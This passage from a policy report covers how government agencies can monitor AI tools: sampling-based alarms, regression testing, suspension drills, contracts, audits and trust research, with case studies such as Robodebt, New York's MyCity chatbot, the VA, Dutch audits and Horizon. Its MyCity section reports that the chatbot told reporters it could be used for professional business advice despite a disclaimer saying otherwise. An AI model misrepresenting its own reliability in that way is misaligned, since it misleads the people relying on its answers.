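C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* claims from 200. The chance of an alarm is 1 minus the total probability of zero to five errors. At the normal error rate, this is about 3%, or roughly one false alarm every three years.

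If the tool's sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, the rate of missed errors would roughly double. The agency would then expect four or five errors in its sample, and the alarm would go off in only about three months out of ten. The alarm would have about a one-in-three chance of staying silent for a whole quarter and a one-in-ten chance of staying silent for six months. Meanwhile, the tool would miss about 83 more errors every month.

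Setting the alarm at five errors would catch the doubling in about half of months but would also produce a false alarm about once a year. The agency can do much better only by checking more claims or combining several months' results. The alarm levels below all keep the chance of a false alarm at 2% to 3% for each sample.

| Unflagged claims in the sample | Errors expected normally | Errors expected if the rate doubles | Alarm level | Chance of catching the doubling |
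|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (one month) | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6 | 32% |
| 600 (three months pooled) | 6.9 | 13.9 | 13 | 63% |
| 1,200 (six months pooled) | 13.9 | 27.7 | 22 | 89% |
| 1,000 (one month) | 11.6 | 23.1 | 19 | 83% |

Checking 1,000 claims a month gives a quick and fairly reliable warning, but staff would have to redo about one in seven unflagged claims. Pooling results across months adds no work, but the warning comes later, and if a problem starts halfway through the period, the good months before it will partly hide it.

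Pooling also improves detection less than the table suggests. Six separate monthly checks have about a 90% chance of catching the doubling at least once, almost the same as the six-month pool. Pooling does reduce the chance of a false alarm, from about 17% over six monthly checks to under 3%. An agency could sensibly use both, treating a monthly alarm as a reason to check another 1,000 claims immediately and a pooled alarm as strong evidence that something has changed.

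Even the small sample would detect a complete failure to catch errors. If the tool caught no errors but still flagged 10% of correct claims, about 5.5% of unflagged claims would contain an error, and the first monthly check would have about a 96% chance of raising the alarm.

The agency needs a separate sample of flagged claims because its ordinary reviewers confirm 40% of incorrect flags, so their decisions can't serve as reference answers. A small sample is more informative here. In a monthly sample of 100 flagged claims, about 30 normally contain an error. An alarm triggered by 20 or fewer claims with errors would go off in under 2% of months if precision stayed at 30%, and in more than half of months if precision fell to 20%.

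### Rerunning the same test questions

Monthly re-reviews can show that results have got worse, but not why. To narrow down the cause, the agency can keep a fixed set of past cases or questions with checked answers and run the tool on them after every update. If the tool does worse on the fixed set, the tool itself has probably changed. If it does as well as before but results in the monthly re-reviews are getting worse, the cases or the staff are more likely to have changed.

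Before installing an update, the agency should compare the old and new versions' answers one by one, because the total score can hide a problem. Suppose both versions of a chatbot answer 270 of 300 questions correctly. The new version corrects 15 of the old one's mistakes but makes 15 new ones. If the new mistakes all concern disabled claimants, the agency should not install the update.

Staff need to ask a text-generating tool each question several times. When a rule changes, they have to correct the affected reference answers, or the agency will mark up-to-date answers as wrong. They should also rerun the questions on a schedule, perhaps monthly, in case the supplier has changed something without announcing it.

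### Stopping the tool and correcting past decisions

An alarm is useful only if someone who sees it can act without asking permission. The plan should name one person who can suspend the tool that day, and a deputy. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* suggests measuring how long it takes to shut a system down fully after someone gives the order. An agency can find this out only by holding a drill, which will also show whether enough staff still know how to do the work by hand.

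After an agency switches off a faulty tool, it still needs to help the people the tool has already harmed. Suppose an update doubles the benefits tool's rate of wrong flags from 10% to 20% of correct claims, and the agency takes three months to stop it. If reviewers still confirm 40% of the wrong flags, they will confirm 1,900 of them in those three months instead of the usual 950. The agency should reopen all 2,850 flags that reviewers confirmed in that period, both right and wrong, without waiting for complaints. It can do this only if it has recorded which version of the tool handled each claim.

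### What appeals and complaints can show

The appeals and complaints an agency already receives are a poor substitute for a random sample when measuring an error rate. In the normal year, the agency's reviewers confirm 7,600 flags, half of them wrong. Suppose that one in ten people with a wrong decision appeals, and one in fifty with a right decision. The agency would receive 456 appeals and lose 380 of them, or 83%, even though the true error rate is 50%.

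The number of appeals is just as hard to interpret. It might double because the tool has got worse, or because a charity has started helping people fill in the form. It might fall because the agency has rewritten its letters and fewer people now understand that they can appeal.

Appeals are good at revealing kinds of mistakes that the agency hasn't thought to look for. If a tribunal rejects the method behind a decision, that single case can show that thousands of others are unsound. An agency therefore needs someone to read the reasons decisions were overturned, as well as count how many were.

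### Robodebt: the warnings that changed nothing

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the debt recovery scheme known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019. The system compared the annual income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared while on benefits. If the figures differed and the person didn't supply payslips or other evidence, the system could spread the annual income evenly across the year's fortnights and calculate a debt from the averages. But entitlement depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight. Michigan's unemployment agency made much the same mistake with quarterly wages.

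The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that officials had received warnings from the start. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that its method of averaging income did not fit the legislation. In early 2017, Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, wrote to the head of Human Services about debts she believed were wrong, but the department continued the scheme.

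In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income did not prove that a person owed a debt. Other members reached the same conclusion. The department accepted these rulings for the individuals involved but kept using the method on everyone else.

The government could have appealed to the tribunal's higher tier, which published its decisions, but it didn't. The lower tier's rulings on social security stayed private, so other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of hearing about them. Conceding the point would also have been expensive, because the government was already counting on the scheme's savings in its budget.

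The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a challenge in the Federal Court. In May 2020, it announced that it would repay A$721 million on about 470,000 debts.

Random re-review might not have caught this, because reviewers who followed the department's instructions would also have averaged the income and marked the debts as correct. The tribunal members and lawyers were useful because they asked whether the instructions were lawful. A monitoring plan should therefore send every ruling that rejects a method to a senior lawyer, who has a fixed time to recommend either appealing it or applying it to all similar cases. The person who receives that recommendation should not be responsible for the scheme's savings target.

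### MyCity: nearly two years of fixes

New York City's MyCity chatbot stayed online for 22 months after journalists reported that it was advising businesses to break the law. The news organisations The Markup and THE CITY published their tests on 29 March 2024. The chatbot had given unlawful advice about tips, and had said that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers.

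New York City left its malfunctioning AI chatbot running, and Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it, according to Offenhartz (2024) in *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break*. The first change was a stronger disclaimer telling users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024).

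That summer, the city replaced the chatbot's model, GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 and added controls to stop it from answering questions outside its remit. Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, told a council hearing in September that staff had also looked up every time users had asked one of the questions in the press reports, and had found few other bad answers (citymeetings.nyc, *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot*, 2024). Searching the records was a good idea, but it could only find mistakes that journalists had already found. Fraser also said the city did not collect information that identified users (citymeetings.nyc, *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity*, 2024), so it could not easily have warned the people who had received bad advice.

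At another hearing in October, Alex Foard of the city's technology office said that the chatbot was making fewer errors, but had no figures. Foard, who did not run the chatbot, also couldn't describe how the city had tested it before launch (citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024)). In March 2025, the city expanded the chatbot to cover government services in general.

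New York City staff produced weekly reports on the accuracy of the MyCity chatbot, and users could rate its answers. The New York City Comptroller's December 2025 *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's* MyCity system found that the weekly reports overstated the chatbot's performance.

| What the city reported | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Accuracy above 95% | 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025, when they divided by the number of questions users had asked |
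| Negative feedback on about 2.25% of answers | 50 of the 70 people who rated an answer were unhappy with it (71%) |
| No inconsistent answers in August 2025 | The chatbot refused a question about business rubbish collection, then answered it in detail when they asked again |

The two feedback figures probably describe the same complaints. Users asked just over 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 50 complaints are about 2.3% of that. The city's figure treats everyone who said nothing as satisfied. The auditors' 71% comes from the 3% or so who left a rating, and annoyed users may be more likely to leave one. Neither figure measures accuracy, but experts could have estimated it to within about 4 or 5 percentage points by checking 200 randomly chosen answers.

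Staff reading a log of real questions will also struggle to spot inconsistent answers, because users seldom ask the same thing in the same words. The auditors found inconsistencies by repeating and rewording questions. The chatbot gave no useful answer about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but a detailed one about camps for a "5 year old kid". The auditors worried that this inconsistency would disadvantage people with learning disabilities or with English as a second language.

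The city's technology office disagreed with the auditors' recommendation to probe the chatbot for flaws, saying it already did so. It offered as evidence a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

Cost played a larger part than monitoring in New York City's decision to shut down its chatbot. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of Mayor Zohran Mamdani's transition team read the press coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February 2026, the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the "beta test has ended". It was still offline in July, when City & State published *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026), which covers the city's other uses of AI.

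Adams's officials expected the chatbot to improve, and it may well have. But they never published an error rate at which they would switch it off, so they treated each fix as a reason to keep it running.

### Putting monitoring into the contract

An agency that buys its tool needs the supplier's cooperation to carry out much of this plan, so the contract has to require that cooperation. US agencies have long used quality assurance surveillance plans to check other suppliers' work. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (*46.401 General*), the government's main purchasing rulebook, an agency should write the surveillance plan alongside its description of the work it wants, and specify what it will check and how.

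For the benefits tool, the plan might specify a monthly re-review of 200 unflagged and 100 flagged claims, the two alarm levels, and a deadline for the supplier to investigate an alarm. Writing the plan before signing the contract matters because the agency loses much of its bargaining power afterward.

An agency can also ask bidders to propose the plan, according to *37.604 Quality assurance surveillance plans*. That may help an agency with little technical knowledge, but a bidder has an interest in proposing tests that its product will pass. For defence contracts, *246.401 General* adds a requirement that officials record in the contract file whether a plan is needed, except for purchases under simplified procedures. The government has been rewriting the main regulation, but the new version's table of contents still includes the section on surveillance plans, according to Schwabe's *Part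 46* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new versions.

OMB's AI purchasing memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), adds more specific terms, some in firmer language than others.

| Contract term | How firmly OMB asks for it |
|---|---|
| The agency can regularly monitor and evaluate the tool, for example every quarter | Required |
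| The agency uses its own test data in independent evaluations | Required; the data should resemble real cases and stay hidden from the supplier |
| The supplier gives the agency the access and time to test | Required, unless the agency lets the supplier do the testing under close watch |
| A new version must meet performance standards, or the supplier restores the old one | Encouraged |
| The supplier gives notice before adding new AI features | Agencies should consider it, where relevant |
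| The agency sets criteria for retiring the tool | Expected where practicable |

The memo's wording is weakest on version changes and new features, although these can alter a tool overnight. An agency with a right to test every quarter but no right to be notified of changes could use a worse model for almost three months before its next test. It would do better to treat both rights as essential, and to add two terms that the memo's list of contract terms doesn't spell out: a record of which version produced each output, and a right to suspend the tool without paying a penalty.

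The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has tried to put some of this into a standard contract clause for language models. Its March 2026 draft would have let the government suspend a system for "performance issues", according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*. Suppliers would also have had to offer a new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days before a major replacement and 15 days before a minor one, according to the consultancy Winvale. Thirty days would be enough to run the fixed test questions on both versions. Industry objected, and in June the agency asked for comments on a substantially revised version, described in the law firm Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

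### The VA's missing reports

The VA's inspector general found in 2026 that the department had no reliable way of noticing when its chat tools harmed a patient. The department lets staff use two general-purpose tools with patient information, Copilot Chat and its own VA GPT. Staff had shared 135 prompts through an internal app, and the inspectors classed 79 of them as clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising.

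The department had not classed either tool as high-impact, so the federal minimum practices, including monitoring, did not apply. It had given that label to Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, and the inspectors thought that most of the shared clinical prompts did a similar job. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds pages, while these tools write new text that can go into a patient's record. In April the department reported full compliance for 90 high-impact uses, but those did not include the two chat tools, so the report is not evidence about them.

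Hospital staff report errors and near misses to a patient safety system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. The search could have missed problems the tools caused, because the system had no category for AI and staff would probably have filed an error involving AI under what happened to the patient. The department also had no way to identify which records AI had helped to write, so nobody could go back and check them.

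AI-assisted clinical notes at the VA are likely to contain some mistakes. The VA Office of Inspector General cites a study of AI-written notes with a hallucination rate of 1.5%, in which 44% of the false statements could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected them. That study tested a different set-up, so its rates may not apply to the VA, and the inspectors did not establish that any patient had come to harm. To measure its own error rate, the department would have to start labelling AI-assisted notes, then check a random sample against the original records.

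VA leaders told the inspectors that they wanted staff to get access quickly and had followed White House guidance to avoid unnecessary bureaucracy. Under that guidance, agencies should also match their precautions to the risk. Coordination was also poor. The department's patient safety centre had met only once with the office responsible for digital health to discuss AI.

In January 2026, before completing its review, the VA Office of Inspector General (2026) warned that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The department then gave the patient safety centre a seat on an AI committee and began work on an AI category for the reporting system. It has also promised rules for clinical use of the tools, which staff already have, with performance tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards. The target date is April 2027.

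## Independent checks and public access to the evidence

Managers who want staff to have a tool quickly, as the VA's did, have little reason to look for problems with it, and suppliers have even less. A supplier can produce a misleading figure without lying, because whoever runs a test also chooses the cases, decides what counts as a mistake and can leave out bad results. Suppose a tool's true accuracy is 85%, and its supplier tests it on 100 cases at each of five agencies, then advertises the best score. Chance alone will raise that score to about 89% on average, even if the supplier marks every answer honestly.

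### Who should do the checking

A good checker has no stake in the answer, has access to the tool and its cases, and writes a report the agency can't suppress. By these criteria, the usual candidates rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest.

| Checker | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Audit office** | Can usually demand the files, and reports to the legislature | May check procedures instead of counting errors |
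| **Outside researcher with access** | Often the best at designing a test | The agency can refuse access or withdraw it |
| **Another government body** | Knows the field and may have powers to inspect | May answer to the same minister |
| **Internal reviewer** | Quick, cheap and close to the work | Works for the people who want the tool |

The ranking holds only if all four do the same test equally well. A careful internal test of 1,000 cases is better evidence than an audit office's review of the paperwork. An agency can combine internal and outside checks cheaply by doing the measuring itself and having auditors re-mark a sample, as Canada's auditors did with the tax agency's call reviews. Researchers need a written right to publish whatever they find. The Colorado trial was useful to other states because its researchers could report that the tool saved four seconds.

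Even a checker from the same ministry can find serious faults. In February 2026, the Dutch justice ministry's inspectorate reported on OxRec, a tool that probation staff used to predict whether suspects and offenders would commit another crime. Since 2018, the probation service had been using the tool's formula for suspects on convicted people, and vice versa. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of the service's recommendations misjudged the risk as a result. OxRec also relied on old data about Swedish prisoners and left out serious psychological problems, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). The service has stopped using OxRec, though the ministry wants to bring it back once the service has fixed it. Working out a few cases by hand in 2018 would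 probably have exposed the swap.

### The Dutch audits of government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) has audited government algorithms for longer than most audit offices. It published an audit framework in 2021 and applied it to nine algorithms the next year. The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and includes ethical questions in all four areas.

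*Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* (van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen) describes how auditors read the agency's documents, interview its staff and rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then judge how much risk remains. An ineffective safeguard normally means a high remaining risk, unless the context or another measure reduces it. In the 2022 audit, an algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on even one important point, and three of the nine algorithms passed.

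| What the algorithm does | Result | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Passed | |
| Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Passed | |
| Alerts councils to welfare payments worth checking | Passed | |
| Helps award housing benefit | Failed | IT management |
| Helps assess state pension claims | Failed | IT management |
| Screens businesses' claims for Covid support | Failed | IT management |
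| Checks the quality of passport photos | Failed | Outsourcing, bias, privacy, IT management |
| Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed | Bias, privacy, IT management |
| Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed | Outsourcing, IT management |

The IT failures were mostly about access. None of the six agencies that failed could show that only the right staff were able to access the data or change the algorithm. An agency that doesn't know who can change a tool can't be sure that last year's test results still apply to it.

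The auditors deliberately picked algorithms they thought risky, and Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) warns against generalising from them, so the one-third pass rate may not hold for Dutch government algorithms as a whole. All three algorithms that passed were technically simple, and neither of the two complex ones passed.

A pass also doesn't mean that an algorithm is accurate, since an agency could pass without publishing an error rate. The auditors found that agencies often took the absence of error messages as proof that a system worked. Nobody had properly analysed the decisions on Covid support, so the Algemene Rekenkamer could not say whether the scheme was accepting and rejecting the right businesses. Most of the agencies also didn't check for bias.

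The minister responsible for digital government promised to act. The police and the migration service were less receptive, and the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls their response particularly worrying.

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about all their AI. They listed 433 systems, including experiments and systems they had dropped. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations didn't know whether the system was living up to expectations, sometimes because nobody had set any goals for it. They rated abandoned systems more favourably, saying that 58% had performed as expected or better. Some of those ratings may well be accurate, since organisations also dropped systems because they lacked the staff to develop them. The court also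 identified an incentive to classify systems as low risk, because the EU's AI Act puts heavier duties on high-risk ones.

The court's 2026 audit of a police system called iTrechter shows most clearly what this kind of audit can miss. The system analyses data from sensors such as number plate cameras and alerts officers when a vehicle fits a profile of criminal behaviour. The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them at least partly. But Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* reports that the police did not track what the alerts led to, so nobody could work out how many alerts officers followed up or how many of those were right. A benefits agency in the same position would not know its tool's precision, even though the tool was well documented.

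The auditors told parliament that the police had also done nothing to limit indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking profile picks out one group more than others (Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026).

van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen believe that the audits have made agencies more careful, especially about privacy. They work for the Court of Audit, so this is another case of an organisation assessing its own work. The improvement they describe is in documentation, which is easier to observe than better decisions.

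### What British audit committees should ask

In Britain, the National Audit Office's May 2026 guide is for audit and risk assurance committees, which advise the boards of public bodies on whether their controls work. It suggests 38 questions under nine headings:

- innovation
- AI strategy
- leadership and skills
- data
- security
- pilots
- scaling up
- guardrails
- workforce and culture

To expose a badly run project, committees should ask how the organisation will decide whether to stop, expand or redesign a pilot, how it will measure success, and whether it has a "robust, planned and resourced testing regime". They should also ask whether someone is clearly accountable for AI in the products it buys, and whether the data are fit for purpose.

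None of the 38 questions covers how often the tool is wrong, or how often staff are wrong without it. This is surprising because elsewhere in the guide the National Audit Office is sceptical about benefits. It warns that saving a few minutes on many tasks rarely adds up to large savings for an organisation. It also argues against judging experiments by the same value-for-money test as established technology. That is fair for an early pilot, but a committee needs numbers once a tool affects people's claims.

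A manager who has never seen an error rate could answer every question in the guide to a committee's satisfaction. The committee should at least also ask how many mistakes the tool and the staff each make on the same cases, who counted them, and whether the committee would have been told if the result had been bad.

### An outside test of state chatbots

Outsiders don't need permission to test a tool that the public can use. For *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho and colleagues found chatbots on the unemployment websites of 25 US states and asked each three questions. They counted an answer as helpful if it dealt with the question directly or linked to a page that did.

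Only 14 of the 25 chatbots gave a helpful answer when asked how to file for unemployment insurance. Eight listed the documents a claimant needs, and six gave a relevant answer about someone who had quit a job because of health problems. When asked about documents, New Jersey's chatbot replied that pandemic benefits had ended, which might have led a claimant to think no benefits were available.

Most of these chatbots matched questions to prepared answers. Five appeared to generate their own text, and the researchers gave those a harder test of 11 questions.

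| State | Right | Wrong or unreliable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Mississippi | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Florida | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Michigan | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| South Dakota | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Michigan's row may be too generous, because the article also describes two questions about dates that its chatbot got wrong.

The chatbots that generated text were much more helpful than the others, but their mistakes were harder to spot. They answered well when a claimant insisted that being unhappy at work was enough to qualify, but did worse with numbers and dates. Florida's chatbot correctly explained that total earnings must be at least 1.5 times those in the best quarter, then treated $7,000 as too little for someone whose best quarter was $3,000. The threshold for that person is $4,500. Someone who believed the chatbot might never apply, and a satisfaction survey would be unlikely to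 reveal the mistake.

Claimants bear most of this risk. US courts generally don't hold an agency to wrong advice from its staff, and Ho and colleagues expect courts to treat wrong advice from chatbots the same way.

The results also add context to the states' own claims. Georgia had said that its chatbot "accurately identified requests 99% of the time", but it couldn't answer the question about documents. One failure doesn't disprove that figure, which refers to recognising requests rather than answering them. New York's chatbot had won an innovation award, but it failed all three questions.

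Three questions are too few to rank the states. The researchers also didn't have the chatbots' logs, so they couldn't know what claimants usually ask. They ran the test in July 2025, and some of the chatbots have probably changed since. But any state could have afforded to run the same test before launching its chatbot.

### Contracts and registers

Outsiders have no direct access to a tool such as an agency's fraud detector, so they need the agency's permission to test it. The agency can't give that permission if it has signed a licence like the one the American law school was offered.

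A contract can prevent checks without banning them. The Dutch agency that checks passport photos had outsourced developing and running its algorithm under a contract that didn't clearly specify how the algorithm should work. The Algemene Rekenkamer found that the agency could no longer check whether the tool served its purpose. This matters because such software may misjudge photos of people from some ethnic groups more often than others.

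US federal agencies must now secure the access they need for testing, but a city or school has to negotiate it. The contract should also let the agency publish the results and share them with auditors and researchers, because private testing does little for claimants.

Public registers are supposed to let people see which tools exist. Only 5% of the 433 Dutch systems were in the national register in 2024. That figure overstates the gap, because not every system has to be registered, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. But if registration depends on the risk rating, an organisation can keep its own system out by rating it as low risk. In Britain, central government departments and some of their agencies must publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions, according to the National Audit Office.

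Claims in a register can be false. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, for example, still contradicts the results of the city's own pilot.

### The asylum papers

Freedom of information law is another way to get the evidence, but departments can refuse requests. The Home Office refused a request for information about how it had evaluated its asylum tools. On 8 June 2026, the Information Commissioner, who rules on such disputes in Britain, sided with the department. The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) cites two exemptions, one for the formulation of government policy and one for information provided in confidence.

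Both exemptions have a sensible purpose. Officials will write more frankly about an unfinished tool if they don't expect their notes to be published, and people outside government may describe a problem only in confidence. These reasons are much weaker for test results. A count of the facts missing from a sample of summaries doesn't reveal anyone's advice and need not reveal a supplier's secrets. The number of decisions that reviewers checked in the pilots also seems to need no protection. The Commissioner decided only that the law allowed the refusal, so the ruling is not evidence of whether the tools work.

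A legal opinion for the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, argues that the secrecy around the tools is itself probably unlawful. The opinion, by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, relies partly on a public body's duty to make reasonable inquiries before it acts. It argues that this duty could require the Home Office to investigate the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of bias and whether the department could save the same time without AI. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* summarises the 84-page opinion.

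The barristers also argue that fairness entitles asylum seekers to know that officials are using AI on their claims and to see the summary. They understand that applicants are currently neither told about the AI nor shown the summary. A campaigning group commissioned the opinion, and a court might reject this argument. But neither of the Commissioner's exemptions is a good reason to withhold from applicants a summary of their own words. Showing it to them would also help check its accuracy, since they know what they said. It would take time, and some applicants would probably add to their story, which officials would have to deal with.

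The government's best answer is the minister's statement to parliament that officials must read all the evidence anyway. But the opinion finds no safeguard that makes officials check a summary against the transcript.

### Horizon and the presumption that the computer is right

An asylum seeker who suspects a mistake in a summary has to challenge it without seeing the summary. Subpostmasters, who ran Britain's post office branches, were in a similar position with Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, which turned out to be faulty.

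English law made these convictions easier. Until 2000, prosecutors who wanted to use a computer's records had to show that the computer had been operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended dropping the rule because sound prosecutions might fail on a technicality. The Post Office had also wanted the change, according to the Law Gazette. Since the rule was dropped, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

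In principle, a defendant only needs to produce enough evidence of a fault to raise doubt, and the prosecution must then prove that the system worked. In practice, the subpostmasters could see a shortfall on the screen but not its cause. The Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of Horizon's faults. Without those records, defendants had little evidence to offer, so the presumption stood, and each conviction made Horizon look more reliable to the next court. Parliament eventually quashed the convictions through an Act that became law on 24 May 2024, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes.

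The government accepts that the scandal exposed the limits of the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing it, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). But according to DIGIT, a technology news site, the government also blamed the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said no change to the presumption could stop someone from misleading a court.

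Under the old rule, the Post Office would have had to say something about Horizon's reliability in each case. A dishonest prosecutor can hide a fault log under any rule, but a false statement is easier to expose than silence. Going back to the old rule for every text message and phone record would waste time. A narrower rule could apply when the case depends on the software's own calculations, as the Horizon cases depended on the balances it produced.

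The presumption was still in force in the second half of 2025, after the public inquiry had published the first volume of its final report. At that time, Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform.

The presumption applies in court, but Robodebt and HMRC's travel-data check put people in much the same position outside it. In each case, the agency was better able to check its method than the people it was accusing.

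### What a published evidence file should contain

An agency can make challenges fairer by publishing its evidence before anyone has to ask. The assurance record that Yorke proposes is a good start, but outsiders also need to know how the staff perform and who did the test. For the hypothetical benefits tool, a file could be as short as this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | The tool picks out claims for staff to look at again. It does not stop payments. |
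| **Sample** | 1,000 claims drawn at random from all those received between March and May 2026. Experts found errors in 50. |
| **Baseline** | Staff without the tool found 15 of the 50 errors and wrongly queried 45 of the 950 correct claims. |
| **Errors by type** | The tool missed 10 of the 50 errors and wrongly flagged 95 of the 950 correct claims. |
| **Errors by group** | The tool wrongly flagged 9 of 50 correct claims from people who needed an interpreter (18%) and 86 of the other 900 (10%). |
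| **Date** | Test finished in June 2026. Next test due by June 2027, or when the rules change. |
| **Version** | Version 3.2, at the current threshold |
| **Evaluator** | The state audit office, which drew the sample itself and kept it from the supplier |
| **Known gaps** | Too few interpreter cases to tell whether the difference is real. No test on income that claimants hid. No test of whether staff catch wrong flags. |

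A reader can learn more from these few lines than from the tool's overall accuracy in this sample, which is 89.5%. The tool finds far more errors than staff do, but it also inconveniences about twice as many people whose claims are correct. A charity that helps people with poor English would know what to ask about next. The margin of error on the 18% is about 11 percentage points, so the agency should test more of those cases before dismissing the difference or calling the tool biased.

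Publishing error counts doesn't show fraudsters how to avoid a flag, though agencies sometimes object that it would help them. Publication might help them if the file explained which facts raise a claim's score. The agency should still hold back the test cases and merge groups so small that a reader could identify someone. It can let auditors see the withheld material in private.

An agency will most want to leave the entry for known gaps blank, and Horizon is a good reason not to allow that. The agency should add every fault it learns of, with the date and the versions affected. If a fault might have affected a decision that someone is challenging, the agency should tell that person. It should also keep old files online when it updates the tool, because someone who appeals in December against a March decision needs the evidence for the version that handled their claim.

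## Whether trust follows evidence of accuracy

An agency can publish honest evidence about a tool without changing anyone's opinion of it. If trust follows evidence, it should rise when people learn that a tool is accurate and fall when they learn that it isn't. An agency has to check both, because a leaflet that raises trust in an accurate tool might raise trust in an inaccurate one by just as much.

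Warranted trust in a tool would change if the evidence about the tool changed. To test whether people's trust does this, researchers have to vary the tool's accuracy, or what people hear about its accuracy, and keep everything else the same. Most research on public attitudes isn't designed this way. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that nearly 60% relied on surveys and about 12% on survey experiments.

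### What people say, accept and do

Researchers measure at least three things they call trust. Stated trust is how much people tell an interviewer they trust a tool. Acceptance is whether they agree that an agency should use the tool, or are willing to use it themselves. Reliance is what they do when the tool gives them an answer.

In public services, how much people rely on a tool can easily differ from how much they trust it. A claimant who distrusts a benefits chatbot may use it anyway because the phone queue is two hours long. Another may trust the chatbot but still ring the office to check its answer, because a mistake would cost a month's rent.

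In the oil-drilling game run by Solans and colleagues, players' acceptance ratings differed little between the most and least accurate tools. The best tool's suggestions were worth about 74 points a click in the game, and the worst tool's about 33. Players with the worst tool more or less ignored it, clicking about as far from its suggestions as they would have by chance. Yet in the survey afterwards, most players gave their tool 20 to 30 points out of 40 for acceptance, and the median differed by less than five points between the best tool and the worst.

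People's general worries can also be a poor guide to their choices. In *AI-driven public services and the privacy paradox* (2022), researchers asked 1,048 people whether they would download an app for a public service that used AI. They had general concerns about privacy, but the amount of personal information they would have to share made no difference to their answers. The study measured only intentions, since nobody had to download anything.

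The largest recent survey on government AI, reported in the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), is even further from measuring reliance. It measured how confident people across OECD member countries were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes.

| Outcome | Share who were confident |
|---|---|
| Services better suited to individual needs | 43% |
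| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | 37% |
| Fair treatment | 35% |
| Openness about where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

On average, 35% of people were not confident about any of the six outcomes. This figure doesn't measure how well any tool performs, because the question was about how agencies could use AI in the future and accuracy wasn't one of the outcomes. Half of the respondents had only a general idea of what AI means, and the OECD warns against treating the answers as fully informed, stable attitudes.

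Staff surveys have the same weakness, as Colorado found when all eight adjudicators liked a tool that saved them four seconds.

### Hearing about accuracy and seeing it

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran large randomised experiments on members of the public who made predictions with a model's help. They studied the model's stated accuracy, which was its score on held-out data (cases not used in training), and its observed accuracy, which was how well it did in front of the participants. To measure trust, they counted how often participants changed their predictions to match the model's and asked them how much they trusted it.

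Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and what people observed could change the effect of the stated figure. Earlier research summarised by Solans and colleagues suggests that a claim of accuracy increases reliance only up to a point, and by less than seeing the tool get things right. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) reports that a high claimed accuracy raised people's trust, but the effect shrank once they experienced lower accuracy.

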